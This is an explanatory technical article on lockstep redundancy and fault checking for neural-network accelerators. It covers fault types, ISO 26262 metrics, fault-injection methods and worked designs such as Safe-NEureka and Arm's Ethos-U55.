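# Lockstep redundancy for neural-network inference: what duplicated modules and their checkers catch and miss

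## What lockstep redundancy is and how a hardware fault corrupts an inference

Lockstep redundancy is a way to catch hardware faults in a computer. Two or more copies of the hardware run the same computation, and a circuit or program compares their results. If the results differ, at least one copy has gone wrong. Engineers have built machines this way since the 1960s, mostly with ordinary processors. They now also use lockstep for neural-network inference, which means running a trained network on new inputs, because cars, satellites and factory robots act on the outputs and the chips can produce wrong outputs without any visible sign of a fault.

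In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a small Linux board while a cyclotron fired protons at it, to learn how such a board might behave in space. The classifier ran on an accelerator, a circuit built for the arithmetic of neural networks. It processed pictures in blocks of 100, drawn from a pool of ten. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", though the pool contained no bird. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The process kept running, the operating system logged no related message, the power readings were in range, and a memory test had passed just before the block began. The classifier kept answering "bird" until a routine scheduled reload of the accelerator.

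The physical cause of that episode is unknown. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) simulated errors with a known cause by flipping single bits inside networks that detect objects in street scenes. In one scene, a single flipped bit erased every object the network had found. In another, with a different network, a flip produced several nonexistent objects directly in front of the car. The flips were made in software, so the results don't show how often this happens in real hardware.

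### Inference as the hardware sees it

Running a neural network consists mostly of a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, which are fixed during training, are stored in memory. The activations, which are the input data and each layer's output, stream through the chip. An array of multiply-accumulate units multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products. A controller determines which weights to load, when a sum is complete and where the result goes.

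A common layout is the systolic array, a grid of identical multiply-accumulate units. In the version that Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, studied, each unit holds one 8-bit weight. Activations flow from left to right along the rows and partial sums flow down the columns, so that column *c* computes

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_r a_r\, w_{rc}$$

where *a* is the activation on row *r*, *w* the weight stored where that row meets the column, and *b* a constant called the bias. The sum needs a 32-bit register because products of 8-bit numbers soon outgrow 8 bits. Afterwards a rounding stage shifts the sum to the right, clips it back to the 8-bit range and passes it on through a non-linear function, and the result becomes an activation for the next layer.

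Suppose a stored weight is 5, and a defect holds the bit worth 64 at 1. The unit then multiplies by 69 instead of 5, so with an activation of 10, the column's sum is 640 too high. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) states the general rule that an error *e* in a weight shifts the column's result by *e* times the activation, for every product that uses the weight. If the intended weight already has a 1 in that position, the defect changes nothing, so the same broken chip can compute one layer correctly and the next one wrongly.

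A flipped bit in an activation tends to be shorter-lived but spread wider, since the activation travels along its row and enters the sum of every remaining column. The effect also depends heavily on which bit flips. In Qutub's detectors, which used floating-point numbers, the damage came from flips in the bits that set a number's scale, while flips in the bits that hold its digits had no relevant effect.

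The running sums are even more sensitive to faults. Jonckers and colleagues simulated an accelerator, flipped one random register bit at a random moment in each run, and compared the outcome with a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. Flips in the 32-bit accumulator changed it up to about 25% of the time in a simple three-layer network for handwritten digits, but only about 2.5% of the time in a convolutional network on the same digits. When the convolutional network was adapted to a harder set of colour photographs, which it classified with 71% accuracy, the worst case rose to 30%. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the accumulator's sensitivity to its width, which lets one flipped bit change the sum enormously, and to the long time a sum stays there while it grows. They attribute the difference between datasets to the network's lower confidence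 on the photographs, which lets a smaller error change the predicted class. An accelerator's sensitivity to faults therefore depends on the network it runs.

A fault in the accelerator's small controller often corrupts the result without stopping the machine, which is worse than a crash. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, injected 100,000 bit flips into the unprotected controller of an accelerator intended for satellites. The flips that had a visible effect mostly caused wrong results and seldom hangs, because a corrupted counter would reach its end value early and the accelerator would skip part of the work. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, found a similar pattern in a commercial design. The block that sequences data to and from the multipliers was the most sensitive.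 The block that applies the non-linear functions takes up almost the same area but was far less sensitive, since those functions tend to mask small errors. Faults in the clock and power block caused only crashes, with no silent errors.

Controllers also stall. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a network that selects collision data at the Belle II particle-physics experiment, and recorded many deadlocks, timeouts and malformed output packets. Their injection rate was several orders of magnitude above the natural one, and they did not look for well-formed but wrong answers, so their work does not conflict with the satellite result. Their measurements also show that comparing only final outputs can delay detection. The mean time to failure was 44 microseconds when they monitored the links between stages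 and 110 microseconds when they monitored only the final output, because parts of the pipeline had stopped well before the output was affected.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between a *fault*, an *error* and a *failure*. In the weight example, the defective register bit is the fault, and the value of 69 instead of 5 is the error. A failure occurs only if the system then delivers the wrong service, such as when a car does not brake because its detector missed a pedestrian.

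Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is a brief disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged, such as a particle strike that flips a bit. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, such as a circuit node stuck at 0 or 1. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, a weak connection may fail only when the chip is hot and work normally on the test bench. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) lists temperature variations, voltage fluctuations and ageing, as well as cosmic rays, as causes of flipped bits.

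A transient fault can cause an error that lasts long after the fault itself. A flipped bit in a stored weight stays flipped until the weight is rewritten, and the 39 birds must have come from corrupted state that no new inference refreshed. Lasting errors matter for safety because the software behind a detector usually tracks objects over several frames and can smooth out a single bad one. When Qutub and colleagues held one bit at 1 through a video sequence, false objects persisted from frame to frame and covered up to 83% of the image, and the detector lost up to 64% of the objects it had correctly found before.

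What follows from a fault falls under one of three headings, which Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, define for graphics processors (GPUs):

- Masked: the fault has no effect on the output.
- Crash or hang: the program or the whole machine stops. The literature calls this a detected unrecoverable error.
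- Silent data corruption: the program finishes, the output is wrong and no flag goes up.

They further divide silent corruption into tolerable cases, where the numbers change but the detected objects do not, and critical ones. In their neutron-beam tests on two older GPU generations, up to 61% of the errors were critical. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits to repair flipped bits, could cut the total error rate about tenfold. It did not remove the critical errors, because many arose in parts of the chip that it does not cover.

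Most single faults are masked. In the satellite accelerator without its protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of random faults led to a wrong result. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), one flipped bit during language-model inference caused abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs, averaged over the models, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. The single-fault figures are not directly comparable, because the GPU experiments hit only instructions the program executed, whereas Tedeschi and colleagues sampled every storage element and wire in the accelerator, busy or idle. Neither is a rate of failure per hour, which also depends on how often faults occur.

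### Copies, checkers and voters

A masked fault needs no response, and a simple timer can catch a hang, but silent corruption calls for a second result to compare against. Dual modular redundancy (DMR) compares two copies, which reveals a disagreement but not which copy is wrong. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) uses three copies and a majority vote, so two good copies can outvote a bad one. The checker is the circuit or program that compares copies and reports a mismatch; the voter turns several outputs into one output or decision. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, point out that the failure of an unprotected voter can bring down the system on its own.

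Safety engineers describe such arrangements as "M out of N", meaning that at least M of the N channels must signal for the safe action, typically a shutdown, before the system takes it.

- 1oo2: either of two channels can trigger the shutdown alone.
- 2oo2: both channels must call for it, so one faulty channel can block it.
- 2oo3: any two of three channels are enough.

The same pair of processors can be 1oo2 or 2oo2, depending on how the designer builds the voter.

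The faults that the copies can catch depend on which parts the designer has duplicated. The duplicated part is called the *sphere of replication*, and anything outside it needs other protection. For example, the engineering company Antmicro added a lockstep option to VeeR EL2, an open processor design. A second "shadow" core runs a set number of clock cycles behind the main one, and a comparator checks its outputs against the main core's delayed outputs. The core's local memories are not duplicated. The shadow core receives the same data as the main core, a little later, so if a memory word is already wrong when the main core reads it, both cores compute from the wrong word and their outputs agree.

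In the bird example, a second accelerator with its own weights and internal state would very probably have disagreed with the first from the 62nd picture on. If the corrupted state had been in external memory that both accelerators read, both would have answered "bird". Duplication also doesn't help if the trained network misreads a faded road sign, since both copies will misread it. A single event such as a voltage drop can also disturb both copies at once.

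Designers distinguish tight from loose coupling between copies. In tightly coupled lockstep, the copies run the same steps within a small, fixed number of clock cycles of each other, and hardware compares them as they run. In loosely coupled lockstep, each copy keeps its own timing and the comparison waits until results are ready, so the checker needs a signal to start comparing. These are working definitions. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues write in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* that tightly coupled lockstep has no precise definition, and they treat loosely coupled lockstep as a family of circuits. Safe-NEureka has features of both. Its two half-arrays run one clock cycle apart, as in tight coupling, but its checker compares only finished blocks of output, as in loose coupling.

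The word comes from marching in close step. Fault-tolerant computers took it up for replicated machines that receive the same inputs and should pass through the same states; Bell's 1ESS telephone switch of the 1960s is an early example with duplicated processors. Makers of automotive microcontrollers later put the whole arrangement on one chip. Doran and colleagues cite the Texas Instruments TMS570 and the Renesas RH850, and give the usual offset between the cores of such products as zero to two clock edges. The price is plain enough. Tyagi and colleagues put the extra chip area of conventional dual-core lockstep at 100%, which hurts more on a large accelerator than on a small control processor. (GPU programmers also say "lockstep", for groups of threads that execute the same instruction together on different data. That has nothing to do with redundancy.)

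### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Whether two copies are enough depends mostly on what the system may do when they disagree. A fail-safe system has a safe state it can enter. For example, a robot arm in a fenced work area can halt, and a false alarm interrupts production. Detection alone is sufficient for such a system if it happens soon enough. The VeeR core is built for this situation. On a mismatch, it signals an external controller and waits for a reset.

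A fail-operational system must keep working despite a fault. It would be unsafe for a satellite to switch off its navigation while avoiding debris, or for a car to stop steering at motorway speed. Flad and colleagues favour TMR for such systems because the vote masks one wrong copy without interrupting service. But TMR may not be feasible on the available hardware. The Belle II network, for example, already takes up so much of its chip that a triplicated version would not fit, and spreading it over several chips would exceed the experiment's limit on delay.

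A middle course is to detect the error and compute again. When the outputs of Safe-NEureka's two halves differ, the accelerator discards the affected block of output and recomputes it. For the simplest layers this takes as little as 90 clock cycles, or 0.18 microseconds at the design's 500 MHz. In the fault-injection tests, recomputing corrected every detected error. Two copies are therefore enough to recover from a transient fault. A permanent fault would cause another mismatch whenever the retry activated it, so the system would still need a spare copy or a safe way to stop.

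## Working out how much fault detection the inference needs

No arrangement of copies and checkers detects every fault, so a designer has to work out how many may slip through. The usual unit is FIT, or failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the raw fault rate λ, which counts every hardware fault, harmless or not.
2. Find the share *h* of those faults that silently corrupt the output in a harmful way.
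3. Set a budget *B* for harmful faults that go undetected, and subtract it from the harmful rate λ*h*.
4. Divide the remainder by the harmful rate. The result is the share *D* of harmful faults that the system must detect.

$$D = \frac{\lambda h - B}{\lambda h} = 1 - \frac{B}{\lambda h}$$

Suppose an accelerator has a raw rate of 500 FIT, a harmful share of 7% and a budget of 1 FIT. The assumed 7% is within the range that Tedeschi and colleagues measured for their unprotected satellite accelerator. The harmful rate is 35 FIT, so the system must detect 34 of every 35 harmful faults, or about 97.1%. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, meeting the budget would cut undetected harmful faults from about one a month to one every 2.7 years.

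Adding a second copy does not change the 35 FIT if the car uses only the first copy's output, because a fault in the second copy can only raise an alarm. The second copy does roughly double the number of alarms. The comparison misses faults that affect both copies in the same way, so these faults must not exceed the remaining 2.9%.

The required detection is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. It would rise to only 98.6% if the harmful share were 14%, but to 99.7% if the budget were 0.1 FIT, which would require a tenfold reduction in the undetected share.

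### The ISO 26262 targets

For road vehicles, the budget comes from the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For levels B to D, it sets two percentages and a rate.

The *single-point fault metric* covers faults that could cause a dangerous failure on their own. It is the share of the safety-related fault rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism:

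$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{undetected harmful}}}{\lambda_{\text{safety-related}}}$$

The *latent fault metric* covers faults that do no harm until another fault occurs. In lockstep, the typical example is a comparator stuck at "equal". The accelerator still works correctly, but the next fault in either copy will go unreported. The metric is the share of safety-related faults that are not latent, after excluding undetected harmful faults from the total.

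The overall failure rate is formally called the *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures*. It is the average hourly probability, over the system's operating life, that random hardware faults cause a dangerous failure. According to the chipmaker Renesas, it describes the finished safety design, whereas the raw rate describes the chip technology.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
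| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Overall failure rate | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

The rate target is required for C and D but only recommended for B, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*. The standard also lets the analyst assess each possible cause of failure individually instead of using the overall rate. Infineon, another chipmaker, describes this evaluation of random failures as separate from the two percentages, so a design has to pass the evaluation as well as meet the percentages.

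The target of 10 FIT applies to a whole safety function, such as emergency braking, including its sensors, computer and actuators. The accelerator gets only part of that. In the example, its budget is a tenth of the target, or 1 FIT.

A design can therefore meet the 99% single-point target and still exceed its rate budget. Suppose all 500 FIT are safety-related and the analyst counts the masked faults as harmless:

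| Harmful faults detected | Rate left undetected | Single-point fault metric | Budget of 1 FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 FIT | 93.0% | missed |
| 85.7% | 5 FIT | 99.0% | missed |
| 97.1% | about 1 FIT | 99.8% | just met |
| 99% | 0.35 FIT | 99.9% | met |

A checker that detected 85.7% of the harmful faults would satisfy the ASIL D percentage but still leave harmful faults undetected at five times the permitted rate. The percentage is relative to the raw fault rate, so a large chip can meet it with many undetected faults. In the top row, the accelerator meets the ASIL B percentage with no detection at all, but only because the network masks most faults. Masking depends on the network, so a cautious analyst may decline to count it. All 500 FIT would then be potentially harmful, and the required detection would rise to 99.8%.

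The reverse can happen with a small chip. Texas Instruments (2021) published figures for a chip that connects controllers to a car's internal data network. Of its 19.08 FIT of safety-related faults, 3.67 FIT remain undetected. That is well below 10 FIT, but the single-point metric is only 80.75%, too low even for ASIL B. Permanent faults make up most of the chip's raw rate and transient faults only 1.20 FIT, so an estimate based on particle strikes alone would miss most of the total.

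High coverage of the largest block is not enough either. The conference presentation *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* analyses a small hardware queue whose error-correcting code covers 99.9% of the faults in its memory. The queue's single-point metric is only 85.35%, because nothing covers the control logic or the active part of the error-correction decoder. An accelerator with protected memories and an unprotected controller has the same problem.

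### What two lower-rated copies can add up to

ISO 26262 lets a designer split a strict safety requirement between two redundant elements so that one or both can be developed to a lower level. This is called *ASIL decomposition*. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus an element with no safety rating. The elements must be sufficiently independent, which means that no single cause may make both fail and a failure of one may not cause the other to fail.

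Two ASIL B accelerators in lockstep do not by themselves make an ASIL D system. Decomposition relaxes the rigour of the development process but leaves the hardware targets at the original level, so the pair together must still meet 99%, 90% and 10 FIT. Identical accelerators work well against random faults, but they share every design mistake, so they lack the independence from design errors that decomposition needs. The split is easier to justify when the second element is of a different kind, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera network.

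### Detection has to come in time

Detection is useful only if the system can respond before harm follows. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the longest time that may pass between a fault and a safe response. Detection and reaction must together fit within this interval.

Suppose the interval is 200 milliseconds, a camera delivers 30 frames a second, and the brakes need 100 milliseconds to respond (again, all assumed). If the checker compares results after every frame, it can take 33 milliseconds to detect a fault. Recomputing the frame takes another 33, for a total of about 167 milliseconds. To reduce false alarms, the designer could make the checker wait for mismatches in two more frames, but the total would then rise to 233 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval.

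A self-test that runs only when the car starts cannot count towards detecting single-point faults, because a fault may occur a minute later. It can count towards detecting latent faults, for which the standard allows much longer intervals. A start-up test is therefore useful for the comparator, but it cannot replace continuous comparison for the multipliers.

### Which editions apply

The targets above come from the second edition of the standard's hardware part. ISO (2018) still lists it as the published edition, marked for revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the third edition. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027, which still looks plausible. The draft exempts systems under development before the third edition is published, so a project that starts now can stay with the 2018 edition.

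ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors in AI elements as well as the network's own mistakes (ISO, 2024). ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and plans to follow it with a multi-part ISO 8800 series. ISO registered the vocabulary part as a project only on 7 October 2026, so the 2024 text will probably remain the reference for some time.

Factory robots and other industrial machines come under IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted. The 2010 edition of its hardware part is still in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Two of the changes the IEC lists matter to designers of lockstep systems. The new edition introduces requirements on common-cause failures and moves the material on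 semiconductors to a separate document, Part 2-1.

### Measuring the harmful share

The raw rate usually comes from reliability handbooks and the chipmaker's own tests. Engineers have to measure the harmful share for the particular accelerator and network, mostly by *fault injection*, in which they introduce a fault, run the network and compare its output with that of a fault-free run. They can do this at several levels of detail.

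Software-level fault injection flips bits in the network's weights or activations. It is fast enough for large networks and needs no knowledge of the chip. But it cannot reach the controller, the address calculations or anything else that has no counterpart in the network's mathematics, so it finds hardly any crashes and misses the faults that make an accelerator skip part of the computation.

Instruction-level fault injection flips bits in the registers that a real processor's instructions use. It works on current GPUs and includes address errors and crashes, but it does not reach the schedulers and other circuits that instructions cannot access. Simulators of a GPU's internal structure include some of these circuits, but *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* points out that they run orders of magnitude slower than the chip and mostly model old designs, because manufacturers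 do not publish the new ones.

Register-transfer-level (RTL) injection works on the design code from which engineers generate the chip. It can flip a bit in any register, including those in the controller, at any clock cycle. It requires access to that code, which usually only the chipmaker or a licensee has. It also leaves out the gates between the registers, where a particle can cause a brief voltage pulse that a register then stores as a wrong value. Gate-level injection covers these pulses and permanent faults at individual gates, but it is slower still, so engineers tend to reserve it for single blocks.

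In a beam test, the real chip runs the network while an accelerator facility fires neutrons or protons at it. The beam reaches every circuit, including those that nobody has modelled. Unlike injection, a beam test gives an error rate as well as a share. Dividing the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre gives the chip's *cross-section*, and multiplying that by the natural particle flux gives the errors per hour. For example, 100 errors after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre give a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level, where about 13 energetic neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, that is 13 errors per billion hours, or 13 FIT. However, a beam test rarely shows which circuit was hit. It also does not measure faults from ageing or manufacturing defects, and a neutron beam does not include the alpha particles that the chip's own packaging emits.

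The number of injections follows from ordinary sampling statistics. To measure a share *p* to within a margin *e*, an engineer needs about

$$n = \frac{z^2\, p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

random injections, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. For a share near 7% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 2,500 injections at 95% confidence and 4,300 at 99%. If the engineer has no idea of the share beforehand, the safe choice is *p* = 0.5, which gives about 9,600 and 16,600. In the worked example, a share anywhere from 6% to 8% would put the required detection between 96.7% and 97.5%, so a few thousand injections are enough.

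Showing that the checker catches 97.1% of harmful faults requires a separate test, in which only harmful faults count. If the checker catches all of 104 harmful faults, the engineer can be 95% confident that it meets the target. With a harmful share of 7%, that takes about 1,500 random injections. A single miss raises the requirement to 165 harmful faults. For a target of 99.9%, the checker would have to catch about 3,000 without a miss. Small counts also limit beam tests. Observing 100 errors determines the error rate to within about 20%, while 10 errors leave it uncertain by roughly a factor of two either way.

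These formulas account only for sampling error. If the injected faults don't resemble real ones, even a million injections will produce an estimate that is precise but wrong.

### The Ethos-U55 campaign

The study of Arm's Ethos-U55 by Tyagi and colleagues is a good example of the whole calculation, partly because they had the commercial design's RTL code. They tested three networks: a small image classifier with 1.1 million parameters (CifarNet), a larger one with 11.2 million (ResNet-18), and a speech recogniser with 23 million (Wav2Letter). For each network they injected more than 2 million faults, one per run, by flipping a random register bit at a random cycle and simulating the run to its end. They counted a silent corruption when a classifier's top answer or the speech recogniser's word error rate changed. The study also covers four accelerator sizes, with 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate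 units.

The paper starts from the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for the whole chip and gives the accelerator a share equal to its share of the chip's area. Relative to a Tesla self-driving chip, that share is 12% for the smallest version of the accelerator and 27% for the largest, which gives a budget of 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but its later limits fit only the higher values.) The paper then converts this budget into a limit per inference. An inference of 0.3 milliseconds lasts 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours, so 1.2 FIT allows a silent-corruption probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ per inference.

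All four versions exceeded their ASIL D limit but stayed within the limit for ASIL B and C, which is ten times higher because those levels allow 100 FIT instead of 10. The paper's introduction puts the corruption rate *below* 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the results section puts it at or above that value, and only the latter fits the conclusion.

Tyagi and colleagues' finding that ASIL B and C are met is based only on the overall rate. They did not calculate the single-point or latent fault metrics. Their raw rates cover only transient faults from alpha particles, they assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memories, and they left out crashes because they considered them easier to detect. These three choices all lower the estimated rate, so the finding that ASIL D is not met is better supported than the finding that B and C are.

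The corruption rate was lowest for CifarNet and highest for Wav2Letter, and it tended to rise with the number of multipliers in the accelerator. The block that moves data to and from external memory could be more sensitive than the activation block with one network and less sensitive with another. Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process cut the blocks' rates by a factor of 3.3 on average, while including pulses in the logic gates raised the rate of every block. A protection scheme designed around one network may therefore be too weak for another.

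Tyagi and colleagues then looked for the smallest increase in area that would reach ASIL D. Duplicating nearly every block met the limit but about doubled the area. Replacing the registers with hardened ones, which particles cannot flip as easily, added about 60% to the area and fell just short of the limit. The best solution combined the two methods. In every version, it duplicated the block that sequences the data and the block that decodes the weights, and in the smaller versions, hardening registers was enough elsewhere. The reported increase in area for this solution is 38% in the abstract but 53% in the results section. Both figures assume that a duplicated block never lets an error through. In a real design, some faults will escape the comparison and count toward the limit.

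### Language models on GPUs

The value of *h* depends heavily on which outcomes count as harmful. The 2026 language-model study tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters by injecting faults on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and found a 21.7% rate of abnormal behaviour. A designer who used that rate as *h* would greatly overestimate the need for comparison, because most of the affected runs crashed, and a timer or the GPU's own error reports can catch a crash. For most bit positions, crashes outnumbered silent corruptions by more than ten to one.

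The silent share also overestimates the harm, because the study counts any changed token (a word or piece of a word) as a corruption. An answer that says "large" instead of "big" counts as much as one that gives the wrong dose of medicine. There is no settled way to count only the harmful changes in free text, and Tyagi and colleagues also call this an open question.

A small set of faults accounts for much of the risk, and an average over random bits doesn't show this. Of 200 silent corruptions that the researchers traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong memory addresses. The most dangerous bit by far was the top bit of a number's exponent, which sets the number's scale. In one case, flipping it turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷. Flipping this bit caused silent corruption in up to 24% of runs, against less than 1% for the low-order bits. The final layer, which chooses the next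 token, was the most vulnerable part of the models, and the normalisation layers, which rescale values, were the least.

### Defective chips in data centres

Injection studies use faults that an engineer has chosen, while data centres show which faults occur in practice. Many of these come from defective chips that passed the factory's tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 silently produced wrong results. If such defects appeared evenly over five years of continuous use, the rate would be about 8 FIT per chip, eight times the whole budget in the worked example.

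AI accelerators have the same problem. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on roughly 16,000 GPUs and attributes six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. That is about 300 FIT per GPU, though with only six events the true rate could be anywhere from 100 to 630. The estimate also excludes any corruption that nobody noticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption, alongside healthy ones. The damage differed widely between machines. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but some runs ended with different weights or showed sudden jumps in the training error.

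These numbers don't transfer directly to a car or a robot, because training loads a chip differently from inference and carmakers demand stricter screening than data centres do. Still, these numbers show a weakness in the calculation, which spreads the risk evenly over all chips. Most chips in a fleet will never have such a defect, but a defective one may give wrong answers every day. A fleet average of 1 FIT is a poor measure of the risk in a vehicle with that chip. The vehicle's safety depends on whether the checker catches the defect, so the injection campaign should include permanent and intermittent faults as well as single flipped bits.

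## Building a tightly coupled pair

Tightly coupled lockstep is still the dominant way to reach ASIL D with processor cores, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). Accelerators are harder to duplicate because their multipliers take up so much of the chip. Several designs therefore split the existing multiplier array into two halves that do the same work, or pair two accelerators that the chip needs anyway, instead of adding a second array. Both approaches reduce speed while the pair is running.

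### The design steps

The designer first sets the boundary of the sphere of replication. Every input that crosses it must reach both copies, and every output must pass the checker. Duplicating a whole accelerator and its memories catches the most faults but doubles the area. Duplicating only the multipliers adds much less area but leaves out the controller, whose faults tend to corrupt results silently.

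Both copies then need exactly the same inputs. If each copy fetched its own data, another part of the chip could change a memory word between the two reads, and two fault-free copies would no longer match. Reading the data once and passing it to both copies, as the VeeR EL2 processor does, is safer, but any error already in the data reaches both.

To run the shadow copy a few cycles behind the main copy, the designer puts registers in front of the shadow copy's inputs. The main copy's results then come out early, so registers hold them for the same number of cycles before the comparison. With an offset of one cycle, an input that reaches the main copy in cycle 10 reaches the shadow copy in cycle 11. If the main copy finishes in cycle 50, a register holds its result until cycle 51, when the shadow copy's result arrives. Each further cycle of offset needs another set of registers at the shadow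 copy's inputs and another at the main copy's outputs. Because of the offset, a voltage drop hits the two copies at different steps of the computation. Designers can separate the copies in other ways too. For example, Renesas gives the two processor cores of a lockstep pair in its R-Car X5H chip independent power switches.

The comparison has to stay off until the delayed copy has started, or every power-up would raise a false alarm. The VeeR design reports an error only when the shadow core is enabled and out of reset.

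The designer also chooses what to compare. An error in a processor's internal registers will eventually change an output, but that may take some time, so Antmicro added the option to compare some of the two VeeR cores' registers directly. An accelerator has far more internal state, so comparing finished results takes fewer resources. The comparison should happen before the accelerator writes those results to memory, because otherwise the next layer may use a wrong value before the checker reports the mismatch.

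For the parts outside the boundary, error-correcting codes suit memories and buses, a three-way vote suits small control circuits, and a timer catches hangs.

### Safe-NEureka's split array

The satellite accelerator Safe-NEureka follows all of these steps, and Tedeschi and colleagues describe it in enough detail to use as a worked example. Its three main parts are a streamer that moves data between the accelerator and memory, a controller that sequences the work, and an engine that does the arithmetic. The engine contains a 4×4 array of processing elements. Each element computes one output pixel across 32 channels, the parallel sets of values that a network calculates for every pixel.

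The designers split the array into two halves of 4×2 elements. In redundancy mode, the streamer sends the same inputs to both halves, and a buffer delays them by one cycle for the shadow half. Both halves compute the same tile, a block of eight output pixels. A second buffer delays the main half's results by one cycle so that they line up with the shadow half's. The accelerator then compares the two tiles bit by bit and writes the result to memory only if they match.

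The check takes very little time. It takes two cycles plus the one-cycle offset for each tile. One of the test layers, with an output of 8×8 pixels and 32 channels, has eight tiles, so checking takes 24 cycles out of about 19,500.

Both halves receive signals from the same controller, so a fault that made it skip a step would affect them alike, and the comparison would not detect it. Safe-NEureka therefore has three copies of the controller with a majority vote. The triplication and the more complex control logic add 240% to the controller's area, but the controller makes up only about 10% of the finished accelerator.

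Error-correcting codes protect the memory and the path to it. Every 32 bits of data carry 7 check bits, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The accelerator reads 288 bits at a time, in nine such groups. The interconnect also encodes the address and the write controls, because a code on the data alone would not detect an intact word from the wrong address. A background circuit periodically scans the memory and corrects single flipped bits before a second flip can occur in the same group.

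### What the redundancy costs

All of this makes the accelerator 15% larger than the unprotected original, which is little compared with the 100% for conventional lockstep. But the two figures don't buy the same thing. A conventional pair keeps its full speed, whereas Safe-NEureka in redundancy mode does half as much useful work at a time. Tedeschi and colleagues measured the following for a layer of 3×3 filters at 500 MHz:

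| | Unprotected original | Halves working separately | Halves in lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20.4 µs | 21.4 µs | 38.9 µs |
| Power | 219 mW | 235 mW | 242 mW |
| Energy | 4.5 µJ | 5.0 µJ | 9.4 µJ |
| Trillion operations per second per watt | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

In lockstep, throughput falls by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. In performance mode, where the halves work on different tiles, the losses are about 5% and 11%. Most of the lost time goes into loading data, because one streamer serves both halves in turn. Layers that filter each channel separately lose more, about 13%.

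The main attraction is the option to switch between modes. The idea comes from processor clusters, where *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2025) explored it for spacecraft. A satellite needs reliable results for collision avoidance but can tolerate an occasional error when it sorts cloudy pictures from clear ones. To change mode, a processor writes to a register while the accelerator is idle, and all later jobs run in the new mode. The register is in the triplicated controller, so a single flipped bit should not turn the comparison off unnoticed, though a software mistake still could.

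Whether switching beats a permanent second copy depends on how much of the work is critical. Let *f* be the share of the work that needs redundancy, measured by its running time on the unprotected accelerator. A fixed pair takes twice the area and no extra time. Safe-NEureka takes 1.15 times the area, 1.05 times as long for ordinary work and 1.91 times as long for critical work. It therefore does more work per unit of area if

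$$1.15\,\bigl(1.05\,(1-f) + 1.91\,f\bigr) < 2$$

which holds as long as *f* is below about 80%. If a tenth of the work is critical, the total running time rises by only 14%. These numbers come from a single layer, so the threshold is rough. But a chip that runs nothing except safety-critical inference gains little from being able to switch.

Halving the speed may be acceptable. In a simulation of whole networks, a small model for detecting people took 5.2 milliseconds in redundancy mode instead of 2.9, and an image classifier took 1.8 instead of 0.9. Both would fit within the 33 milliseconds between camera frames.

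### Going back to the start of a tile

When the two halves disagree, Safe-NEureka recomputes the tile from its start. The accelerator has two address generators, circuits that determine which data to fetch next. In performance mode, each half uses its own. In redundancy mode, one generator drives both halves while the other holds the starting position of the current tile, advancing only after the check passes. After a mismatch, the accelerator returns to that position and reloads the inputs, which are still in memory.

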